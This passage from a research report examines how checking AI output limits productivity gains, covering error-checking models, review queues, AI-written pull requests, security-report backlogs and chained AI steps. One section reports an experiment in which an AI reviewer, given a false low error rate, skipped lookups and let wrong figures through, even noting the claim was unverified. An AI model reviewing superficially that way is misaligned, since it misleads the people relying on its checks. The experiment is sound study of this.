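When a better model cuts the error rate from 30% to 3%, the worker saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors reach users. The worker stops checking once the chance of a remaining error is low enough, and that threshold depends on how hard errors are to find and how much harm they do, not on how many the draft started with. Finished work improves only once drafts are so good that the worker doesn't check them at all. Until then, making errors easier to find improves quality more than making them rarer. If drafts linked to their sources and an error took 2.5 minutes to find instead of five, the share of finished work with an error would fall by half.

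The model also suggests that the 3.6× limit on GDPval would rise as AI improved, because experts would spend less than 109 minutes checking drafts from an AI they had good reason to trust. The rise would be slow at first, because each tenfold fall in errors removes the same number of minutes as long as the error rate stays above the stopping level. If a missed error is serious enough to put that level below 0.1%, going from 90% to 99% accuracy saves as much checking as going from 99% to 99.9%. With the values in the table, the second improvement saves less than a minute, because almost no checking remains at 99%.

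These exact results assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs never introduce new ones, and that the worker decides in advance how long to look. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, slightly more errors remain in the finished work when the model is better. An error remains in 0.84% of finished work when 2% of drafts have one, compared with 0.60% when 30% do. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, the logarithmic rule no longer holds.

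#### Trusting the model too much

Lijo's conclusion about over-trust is more robust because it holds for any curve. A worker who overestimates the model's reliability never checks more than one who judges it correctly, so the work takes the same time or less, and at least as many errors escape.

With the same example values, suppose 30% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes that only 3% do. The worker checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8 and also spends less time on repairs, so each task appears to take about 12 minutes less. But errors remain in 8.5% of the finished work instead of 0.85%, which later adds 46 minutes per task. The net loss is about 33.5 minutes per task. A study that stopped timing when the worker handed in the document would record this as a productivity gain.

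Trusting the model too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses a net of about seven minutes per task.

#### The break-even cost of an error

Few studies report what an error costs later, so Lijo proposes calculating how expensive an error would have to be to cancel the time saved:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ additional errors per task

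If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as a typical error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. Calculating this break-even point avoids choosing a single time to fix every error, which would make little sense when a wrong colour on a slide and a wrong figure in a board paper both count as one error.

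In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study, consultants without AI needed 38 minutes for the whole of the task that GPT-4 did badly. By this method, using GPT-4 for that task was worthwhile only if someone could discover and undo a wrong recommendation within about 48 minutes. That is unlikely if a client has already acted on the advice.

Calculating a break-even cost requires error rates for the finished work both with and without AI. GDPval reports how graders ranked the drafts, but not how many errors would remain after review, so it doesn't provide enough data for the calculation.

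### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to check short briefs that each contained nine figures, three for each of three companies. The figures came from financial reports that the companies filed after the AI models' training data ended, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised them. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine figures saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

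When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of these reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. It usually checked none at an error rate of 2%, and always checked all nine at 10% or higher.

In another test, 30% of briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. By the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later.

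Every error that got through did so because the reviewer never looked up a figure that would have exposed it. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but didn't check anything.

These results support the prediction that over-trust produces faster but worse work, at least for this reviewer. They don't show whether errors stay constant as drafts improve, because nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. They are also weak evidence about people, who don't usually get a written price for each mistake and may lose concentration after many correct drafts.

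Checking may also waste time and money when the checker could do the job itself. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither approach produced errors.

### Checking time in ordinary work

Measurements from real workplaces are much less precise. Most come from surveys, and they often combine checking with other work that AI creates.

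Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and largely reworked or redid only 5%. GDPval's calculation for GPT-5 assumes that experts redo 61%. The gap makes sense because the survey covers newer models, people choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may accept work that an expert grader would rank below a human expert's. The survey suggests that GDPval's assumption is too pessimistic for everyday use.

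The amount of editing doesn't show how long checking took. Someone who changed one word may have spent an hour reading the document, or may not have read the rest of it. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and whether they saved time. Respondents said that about one in six tasks took longer than before they used AI, and that share was about the same whether AI did part of the task or most of it. Some people who took longer may have been doing the task more thoroughly, so the extra time isn't necessarily a loss.

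A survey of 1,500 British office workers found that they spent an average of 5.8 hours a week overseeing AI output, supplying context again, restarting failed sessions and reworking results, according to The Executive Brief's *UK workers lose 5.8 hours weekly botsitting*. That would be about a seventh of a 40-hour week. The survey comes from a research arm of Glean, which sells AI software to companies and may benefit if buyers think their current tools waste time. The figure also can't show whether AI was worth using, because it doesn't include the time AI saved.

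In medicine, the extra two minutes per case that Goh and colleagues measured include both reading the AI's answers and thinking further about the patient, so they don't measure checking time alone either.

#### The claim that half the time goes to managing AI

LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity* reports that Neil Thompson, who directs a research group on technology and the economy at MIT, cited research showing that roughly half of the time people spend using language models goes to managing them, through quality control, bias checks and refining prompts. Thompson was speaking on the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast *AI and Our Time at Work* (2026), and attributed the research to the economist Anders Humlum, but LaMontagne's article doesn't name the paper. If the figure were right, halving this overhead would cut the total time people spend with AI by a quarter.

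*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses about 25,000 survey responses from Danish workers in 11 occupations, collected in late 2024. The survey asked workers to describe any new tasks that chatbots had created for them. When Humlum and Vestergaard categorized the answers, reviewing the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance together made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks. An earlier version of the paper circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

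That is a share of the tasks people listed, not of the time they spent. Most chatbot users had no new tasks. About 8% did where employers had done nothing to promote AI, and 17–18% did where employers had promoted it. Another 26% of the new tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, such as writing rules for its use. Together with quality review and compliance, these make up more than half of the new tasks, which may be how the claim arose that checking takes up half of the time people spend with AI. The sum doesn't support that claim because it doesn't measure time, but checking was a common kind of new work in the survey.

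In the same survey, about 4% of people who don't use AI said that chatbots had added to their workload. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. A student may save an hour on an essay while the teacher spends longer working out who wrote it, and a study that timed only the student would count the whole hour as a gain.

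## Queues that form in front of human reviewers

Checking time includes only the minutes a reviewer spends working on an item. The item usually also waits until the reviewer is free, and that wait can grow from hours to weeks even when each item takes no longer to check.

The simplest model of this wait has one reviewer and items that arrive at random. If an average of λ (lambda) items arrive per day and the reviewer can finish μ (mu) per day, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is:

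average time in the system = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula applies only if μ is larger than λ. It also assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The table is for a reviewer who can handle 10 items a day, so each item takes a tenth of a day's work on average.

| Arrivals per day | Share of the day the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Part of that time spent waiting |
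|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 0.1 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 0.4 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 1.9 days |
| 10 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If a reviewer can finish 10 items a day, going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day adds 19% more work but makes each item take four times as long to get through review, including the wait. Above 10 arrivals a day, the reviewer still finishes only 10 and the backlog keeps growing. At 12 arrivals a day, about 100 items are waiting after 50 working days, and a new one waits ten days. Faster drafting then adds nothing to final output and makes every client wait longer.

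Items start to wait long before the reviewer is fully busy, because they arrive unevenly. The reviewer may have nothing to do on a quiet morning, and can't use that time to review six items that arrive together in the afternoon. A reviewer who can handle 10 items a day has a fifth of their time free for catching up when an average of 8 arrive each day, but only a twentieth when 9.5 do. If items arrived at even intervals and every review took the same time, none would wait until arrivals passed 10 a day.

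Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the time in the system to the size of the pile:

average number of items in the system = arrival rate × average time in the system

If 9.5 items arrive a day and each takes two days to be reviewed, including the wait, the reviewer has an average of 19 items on hand. This relationship, Little's law, holds for almost any queue that isn't steadily growing, so a manager who doesn't know how long reviews take can estimate the time by dividing the number of open items by daily arrivals.

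AI can also make each review take longer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes people merged contained about twice as many lines as a year earlier, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In the example with 8 arrivals a day, reviews that take 20% longer raise the average time, including the wait, from half a day to three days.

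The formula assumes that the reviewer checks every item with the same care, however long the queue is. Reviewers with a backlog often read less carefully or turn work away, so a short wait doesn't prove that they have kept up.

### Pull requests written with AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers at a medium-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. In the example above, a reviewer whose load doubled from 8 to 16 items a day would fall six items further behind every day.

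Merged pull requests per engineer nevertheless rose 2.3-fold while people still reviewed most of them, which counts against the strong claim. The company managed this largely by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

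The company's delivery times look better than they are for the same reason. At the worst point in 2025, a tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to completion, and that figure then fell. For pull requests on which a person had commented, the same figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. These times include some of the coding, so they overstate the wait. But they show that the company recovered by sending fewer changes through careful review, not by making careful review faster.

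The one-reviewer formula explains only part of the delay. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The wait for that first review increased less, so much of the extra delay came after someone had started reviewing.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise with thinner review, so some of the lost review may have been unnecessary. However, counting reversals misses security holes and code that is hard to maintain.

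Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined pull requests in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that 57.7% of the merged ones from AI agents were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The developer who started the agent can sometimes merge its work alone, so a quick merge may mean that no second person looked. After Russo accounted for differences such as size and the agent used, about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open came from differences between projects.

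*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews of agents' work by 400 repeat reviewers during 2025. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

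Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving as their workload grew. Longer waits and fewer comments fit that explanation. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure whether the agents' code improved.

Some reviewers turn down agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared human pull requests in five projects with agents' pull requests, almost all of which came from Devin. Developers merged 80% of the human pull requests and 41% of the agents'. Someone other than the author approved 53% of the human pull requests and 35% of the agents'. Of those approved, developers merged 96% and 95%. The gap in overall merge rates exaggerates reviewers' preference for human work, because human authors merged many of their own pull requests without approval.

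Some changes may be rejected without a careful reading. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one study in which most rejections came from abandoned reviews, duplicates and failed builds or tests, and another in which most rejected pull requests had no comment on any line of code. A lack of comments is weak evidence that nobody read the code carefully, though, since a maintainer can read a bad change and close it without explaining why.

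### Security flaws found faster than people fix them

In security, AI now finds far more flaws than people can check. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let companies and open-source developers search important software for flaws with its Mythos model. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of these reports. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

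Most findings had not reached maintainers. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck. By November 2, outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

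Human reviewers checked about 20 of the candidate vulnerabilities found by AI each day from late August. The total number of candidates grew by about 215 a day from early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At 20 a day, checking the remaining candidates would take more than four years even if AI found no more.

The number of fixes is less certain. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September 8 and November 2, but Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the 217 marked fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, notes that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal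 Security Issues* (2026) reports that by November 30, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%, compared with 4% for the earlier count.

Most of the reported flaws still had no confirmed patch, but the figures don't show how much of the delay comes from overworked maintainers, because some maintainers may have judged a flaw too minor to fix soon. Delay can also create more work, because the longer a flaw stays open, the more likely someone else is to report it. VulnCheck found that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, although the jump could also have come from labeling a backlog of older duplicates all at once.

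### Limits on reports at curl

Curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles, used to pay for reports of security flaws. The payments attracted many worthless reports written with AI, which the maintainers tried to limit. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but most soon stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only partly. Curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026, as Stenberg explained in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

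The worthless reports largely stopped, but the queue grew. By May, more than one report was arriving per day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that unless the team kept pace, "the backlog just grows". About 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, around the same share as before the surge in AI reports, and many others identified ordinary bugs.

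Good security reports can take more of a maintainer's time than bad ones. For a real flaw, someone must verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Filtering out junk therefore can't clear the backlog once most reports are worth reading.

In November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once from Anthropic's new scanning service, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg entered them into the project's system over several days to spare the team, according to his account in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. That evened out the load without reducing it, since the reports waited with him instead. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and classed 36 reports as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs and one as completely wrong. They had raised the standard for calling something a vulnerability, which saves them from writing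 advisories for very unlikely problems. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

### More reviewers or AI reviewers

When reviewers are near full capacity, adding a little more help can shorten the wait a lot. If a second reviewer shares the 9.5 daily items in the earlier example, the average time falls from two days to about an hour of an eight-hour working day. With only one reviewer, removing 1.5 items a day would cut it to half a day.

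Experienced reviewers usually have other work, and reviewing takes time away from it. Xu (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found that after Copilot arrived, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and their own code output fell by 19%. A firm can hire more reviewers, but they need to know the code well enough to judge changes to it.

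Reminders can shorten some of the wait for review. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a randomised trial at Microsoft in which automatic reminders cut the time to resolve overdue pull requests by 60%. Part of the wait was probably due to people forgetting about pull requests, because if every reviewer had been working at full capacity, reminders would mostly have moved delays from one pull request to another.

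The evidence that AI reviewers shorten the queue is weaker. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, and 22% said easier. Most of those who answered questions about AI review said it made their own reviews faster and better. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

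This doesn't show that AI review fails. The people with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, and 82% of respondents already had, which left few others for comparison. Queues can also grow even when reviews get faster, if the number of pull requests rises faster still. But AI comments also add work. Of the respondents who described how they handled these comments, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant. Developers rated a check before human review as the most helpful strategy. Newman and colleagues recommend that pull request authors do this check with AI, which would return some of the work to the people whose coding AI has sped up.

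AI can also sort the queue so that people review the right items first. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that uses simple signs such as file types and change size to predict which pull requests will take the most effort. Reviewers who looked at only the 20% ranked highest by the model would catch 69% of the demanding ones. This result comes from past pull requests, so it doesn't show how much time a team would save.

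Meta went further and let an AI system, RADAR, approve and merge changes it rates as low-risk without waiting for a person. RADAR combines a risk score, an AI review and automated tests. Meta also limits how many changes each type of automated coding task can merge per day. RADAR reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

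Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Even the 35% is hard to interpret, because Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR and people might have approved those quickly anyway. The comparison doesn't show whether people started reviewing the remaining, riskier changes any sooner.

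## Handoffs and runs of consecutive AI steps

A firm can also reduce the number of reviews by letting AI do several steps in a row and having a person check only the last result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues call such a run an AI chain. The latest version, from October 2026, works out when a chain saves human time and looks for signs of chains in data on how people use AI.

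In the paper's five-step example, a data scientist defines the business question and presents the findings. In between, AI finds the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report. The data scientist checks only the draft, so the other two AI steps are automated. This leaves the person with three things to do instead of five.

In this model, someone must check any AI step that stands alone, so AI works unsupervised only within a chain of consecutive AI steps. Checking a draft takes the same time whether AI wrote only the draft or also did the analysis behind it. But a longer chain is more likely to fail, because every step in it has to succeed.

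### One check or several

Suppose AI does three steps, a check takes 10 minutes, and AI repeats any work that fails its check. If each step succeeds with probability q, AI needs an average of 1/q attempts to get it right, and a person checks every attempt. The expected checking time is then:

three separate checks = 3 × 10/q

one final check = 10/q³

| Success rate per step | Three separate checks | One final check |
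|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 57.7% | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 70% | 43 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

One final check takes less time than checking each AI step separately only if the AI is reliable enough, because a single mistake spoils the whole run. The break-even success rate per step rises with the length of the chain, from about 58% for three steps to 67% for five and 77% for ten.

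The best number of steps per check also rises quickly with reliability, from nine or ten at 90% to about a hundred at 99%. Human time per step falls from about 2.9 minutes to 16 seconds, although a person still checks every finished result. In the GDPval calculation, a fixed review of every draft limited the speedup to about 3.6×. If one review can cover more work as AI improves, that limit rises.

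A human step in the middle of a chain of AI steps splits it in two, and the first part needs its own check before the person can build on it. At 90% reliability, the two remaining AI steps would need 22 minutes of checking, compared with 14 minutes for a chain of all three. Having AI do all three steps would therefore save time even if the person could do the middle step instantly.

### Giving AI a step that a person does better

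Giving a step to AI can save time overall even when a person would finish that step faster. Suppose the middle step of three takes a person five minutes, and AI gets it right only 60% of the time. Getting that step right with AI would take an average of 17 minutes of checking. But if the person does it, the whole workflow takes 27 minutes of human time, because it needs an extra check. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the final result, the workflow takes 21 minutes of human time.

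Demirer and colleagues say this overturns comparative advantage, the rule that each step should go to whoever can do it at lower cost. Their own example is more extreme. Its times are in arbitrary units, treated here as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hard step | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| After the hard step | 8 | 4 | 90% |

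If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two steps and AI does the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes of human time. Having AI do all three in a row takes only 15.6 minutes of human time, even though the AI succeeds in only about one in four attempts.

Much of that saving comes from assuming that a four-minute check of the final result is enough to tell whether the first step went wrong, although checking that step's output on its own takes 25 minutes. If the final check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would take longer than the original arrangement. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer for longer chains, but they point out that adding a step can still save time if it lengthens the check by less than the time the step would take on its own.

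The model also assumes that a check catches every failure. In the earlier example, each of the three steps was 90% reliable. If each check misses 10% of faulty results, about 3.3% of accepted reports contain a mistake when each step is checked separately, and 3.6% when only the final result is checked, so chaining the steps adds few mistakes. But early mistakes may be harder to see in a finished report. If the final check misses 30% of faulty results, about 10% of accepted reports contain a mistake.

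Like the GDPval calculation, the model treats each attempt as independent, so it may overstate how much repeated attempts help. It also leaves out the time the AI takes.

Giving every step to AI is not always best. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author, told Burnham that one step that is "super hard for the AI" can undermine the whole operation. If AI succeeded at the middle step only 10% of the time, the ten-minute checks in the simpler example would add up to 123 minutes, so the person should keep the step.

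### The same steps in a different order

The chaining model implies that AI-capable steps are more useful when they are next to one another. With 90% reliability and ten-minute checks, three AI steps in a row need 14 minutes of checking, compared with 33 minutes if human steps separate them. Forecasts of AI's effect on a job often start from the share of its tasks that AI can do, but the model implies that this share isn't enough because it doesn't show which steps are adjacent.

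AI can stop being worth using when the steps it does well are scattered. In another example, Demirer and colleagues take two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes eight minutes by hand. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time and each check takes six minutes, so using AI takes an average of 8.6 minutes of human time, which is slower than doing the step by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person does all four in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both before the person checks the result, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes of human time instead of 16 and cuts the total to 24.2. This saving of about 13% comes entirely from the order of the steps.

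To compare whole workflows, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index, which is higher when AI-capable steps are more scattered. The index is the expected cost of a workflow when the planner knows in advance which steps AI will get right on its first attempt. The planner chains each unbroken run of successes, unless doing the run by hand costs less, and handles each failed step separately.

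If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the order of the steps affects only one part of the index. That part is the sum of the products of each pair of neighbouring steps' success rates, and the index falls as this sum rises. For four steps with success rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, in that order, the sum is 0.91. If the reliable and unreliable steps alternate, it is 0.27. Grouping the reliable steps therefore reduces the plan's expected time by 0.64 units compared with alternating them.

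The index is only a rough guide to what a firm would pay. Under the same conditions, the cost of the best possible arrangement can range from 0.8 to 4 times the index, so a workflow with a somewhat higher index isn't always more expensive.

### Thresholds and the productivity J-curve

Better AI can lengthen chains, but this may not happen gradually. Demirer and colleagues show why with a two-step workflow. The first step is hard for AI and takes a person six minutes. The second is easy for AI and takes a person eight minutes to do, or four minutes to check if AI does it. AI completes the easy step with probability α, which represents AI quality, and the hard step with probability α¹¹.

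| AI quality (α) | Success on the hard step | Arrangement that takes the least human time | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Almost 0% | A person does both steps | 14 minutes |
| 0.70 | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 minutes |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 minutes |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 minutes |
| 1.00 | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4 minutes |

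When α is below 0.5, better AI makes no difference because nobody uses it. Raising α from 0.70 to 0.90 makes AI much better at the hard step but saves only 1.3 minutes, because a person still does that step. At about 0.92, chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile. Human time doesn't drop suddenly at that threshold, but it starts to fall much faster as AI improves. Raising α by 0.01 saves about three seconds just below the threshold and more than a minute just above it.

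If the model is right, a firm just below the threshold gains little because AI is not yet reliable enough for the firm to rearrange the work. The firm might wrongly conclude that AI adds little as long as people do part of the work. In this example, a person still checks every result even with perfect AI, but human time falls from 14 minutes to four, a speedup of 3.5×.

This resembles the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms reorganise around a new technology, then rises once the changes bring benefits. Demirer and colleagues point to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which brought only modest gains until firms had reorganised production around them. Shahidi told Burnham that the costs of adopting AI exceed the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. The two-step example reproduces the slow start and the later rise but not the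 dip, because it leaves out the cost of buying AI and reorganising around it. *Workflows and Automation* also predicts a slow start followed by larger gains, but the reason it gives is that doing one task makes workers better at others.

The thresholds would be hard to predict for a real office because they depend on how reliable AI is at each step and how long each check takes, and few firms measure either. A large organisation has many workflows with different thresholds, so its total output could rise smoothly even if each workflow changed abruptly.

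### Signs of chains in how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues could test three of the model's predictions without measuring how long anyone spent checking. The steps AI does should come in runs. People should be more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the neighbouring steps. And AI should do fewer of the steps in workflows where the steps it can do are scattered.

The tests required data on which steps AI could do, which it was doing, and the order in which people did them. The steps came from O\*NET, an American database that lists about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations. Demirer and colleagues judged what AI could do from earlier human ratings of whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. They measured what AI was doing with Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude models to O\*NET tasks.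 By this measure, people used AI for 13% of the tasks.

O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence. They also used business process descriptions from the American Productivity & Quality Center, a business research organisation, in which working groups of practitioners, rather than a language model, had put the steps in order. These 525 groups of steps had no information about AI, so they matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied that task's labels.

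| Prediction | O\*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI does steps in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orders |
| AI use is more likely next to other AI steps | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4–6 points with controls | Too few data to test |
| Scattered AI-capable steps reduce AI use | No clear association | AI use lower by 0.26–0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

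The runs are longer than chance would produce but still very short. An average of 1.45 steps means that at least 55% of the runs are a single step. For the business processes, that share is at least 84%. If these data reflect how people work, most people were still using AI for isolated steps, so any savings from long chains were mostly still to come.

#### The effect of neighbouring steps

To test the effect of neighbouring steps, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations, using O\*NET's groups of related tasks and a sample of 10,708 tasks. If people used AI for the step just before or just after a task, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to use it for the task itself. Part of this gap arises because some kinds of occupation use more AI for everything. Comparing tasks within the same family of occupations, or within the same group of related tasks,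 reduced the gap to 4–6 points, which is still large next to the overall rate of 13%. With these controls, steps two places away made little or no difference.

This is the best evidence for the model, but it doesn't show that people skip checks between steps. Someone who has already explained a project to Claude may find it convenient to use Claude for the next step too, and still check both results. The Economic Index classifies conversations by how people interact with Claude, not by whether anyone reviewed the output before the next step. Demirer and colleagues therefore counted every kind of AI use. When they looked only at tasks that people mostly delegated to Claude, the association with neighbouring steps was smaller and often not statistically significant. There were fewer of these tasks, which makes an effect harder to detect, but they are also the closest to what the model calls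 automation.

#### The effect of scattered steps

The evidence on fragmentation is weaker. For this test, Demirer and colleagues used a simpler measure that assumes AI does every step it can. They counted the pieces of work that would remain if each run of consecutive AI-capable steps became one piece, then divided by the original number of steps. If AI can do two of five steps, the measure is 0.8 when those steps are adjacent, because four pieces remain, and 1 when they are apart.

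In the O\*NET data, this measure had no clear association with AI use among occupations with the same share of AI-capable tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant negative association, but it used a narrower definition of AI-capable tasks to control for their share than to measure how scattered they were. The October version uses one definition for both, and the association is no longer distinguishable from zero. The paper's conclusion that AI use is more common where AI-capable steps cluster therefore depends on the evidence from business processes.

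Only 15% of the steps in those data resembled an O\*NET task closely enough for Demirer and colleagues to copy its labels, and they counted the rest as steps without AI. The association stayed negative across a range of reasonable cut-offs for how closely a step had to match a task, but its size ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations. Matching by wording could also create some of the apparent clustering. Neighbouring steps often have similar descriptions, so they may match the same O\*NET task and receive the same label even if people use AI for only one of them.

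#### How well a language model can order work

A language model might put similar tasks together because they sound alike, which would create runs of AI steps that don't exist in real work. Demirer and colleagues tested this by shuffling the steps of 345 documented business processes and asking GPT-5-mini to restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance, and recovered the whole sequence for 24% of the processes. They repeated the test with records of 215,715 real cases, including traffic fines, loan applications and hospital care for sepsis. GPT-5-mini got 79% of all pairs right, but only 68% of neighbouring pairs.

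The model's ordering of steps clearly reflects something about how work proceeds, but it is less accurate about which steps are next to each other, and the chaining tests depend on that. Other prompts gave similar results in the main tests. This is only limited reassurance, because the orders from different prompts agreed with one another more than with the practitioners' order, so they may share the same mistakes.

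Some O\*NET tasks also have no natural order because they belong to different workflows. An allergist, for example, examines patients and does research. Demirer and colleagues repeated the tests with only the tasks that workers do often, using twelve definitions of "often". Runs of AI steps were longer than the random average under eleven of the definitions, but clearly outside the range of chance under only four.

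The data on AI use are imprecise too. For example, communicating traffic and crossing rules to students and adults counts as an automated task, but people who ask Claude about traffic rules are unlikely to be crossing guards at work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat records tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities found in many occupations. They also found that in most of the occupations and tasks where generative AI is used, fewer than half of workers use it. A task can therefore count as done by AI in these data even if most people still do it without AI.

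The tests measure where people use AI, but they don't include checking times, error rates or counts of finished work. They also describe AI use at a single point in time, so they can't show whether firms reorganise suddenly when AI reaches a threshold. A direct test would give teams the same steps in different orders, or vary how many steps AI did between checks, and then measure human time and remaining errors.

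### Handoffs between people

Work also slows down when it passes from one person to another. Whoever receives it has to learn what the last person did, why they did it and what remains. Demirer and colleagues call the time this takes a hand-off cost, and it depends on where the work changes hands. A half-finished analysis is harder to pass on than a signed-off specification, because the next person must reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

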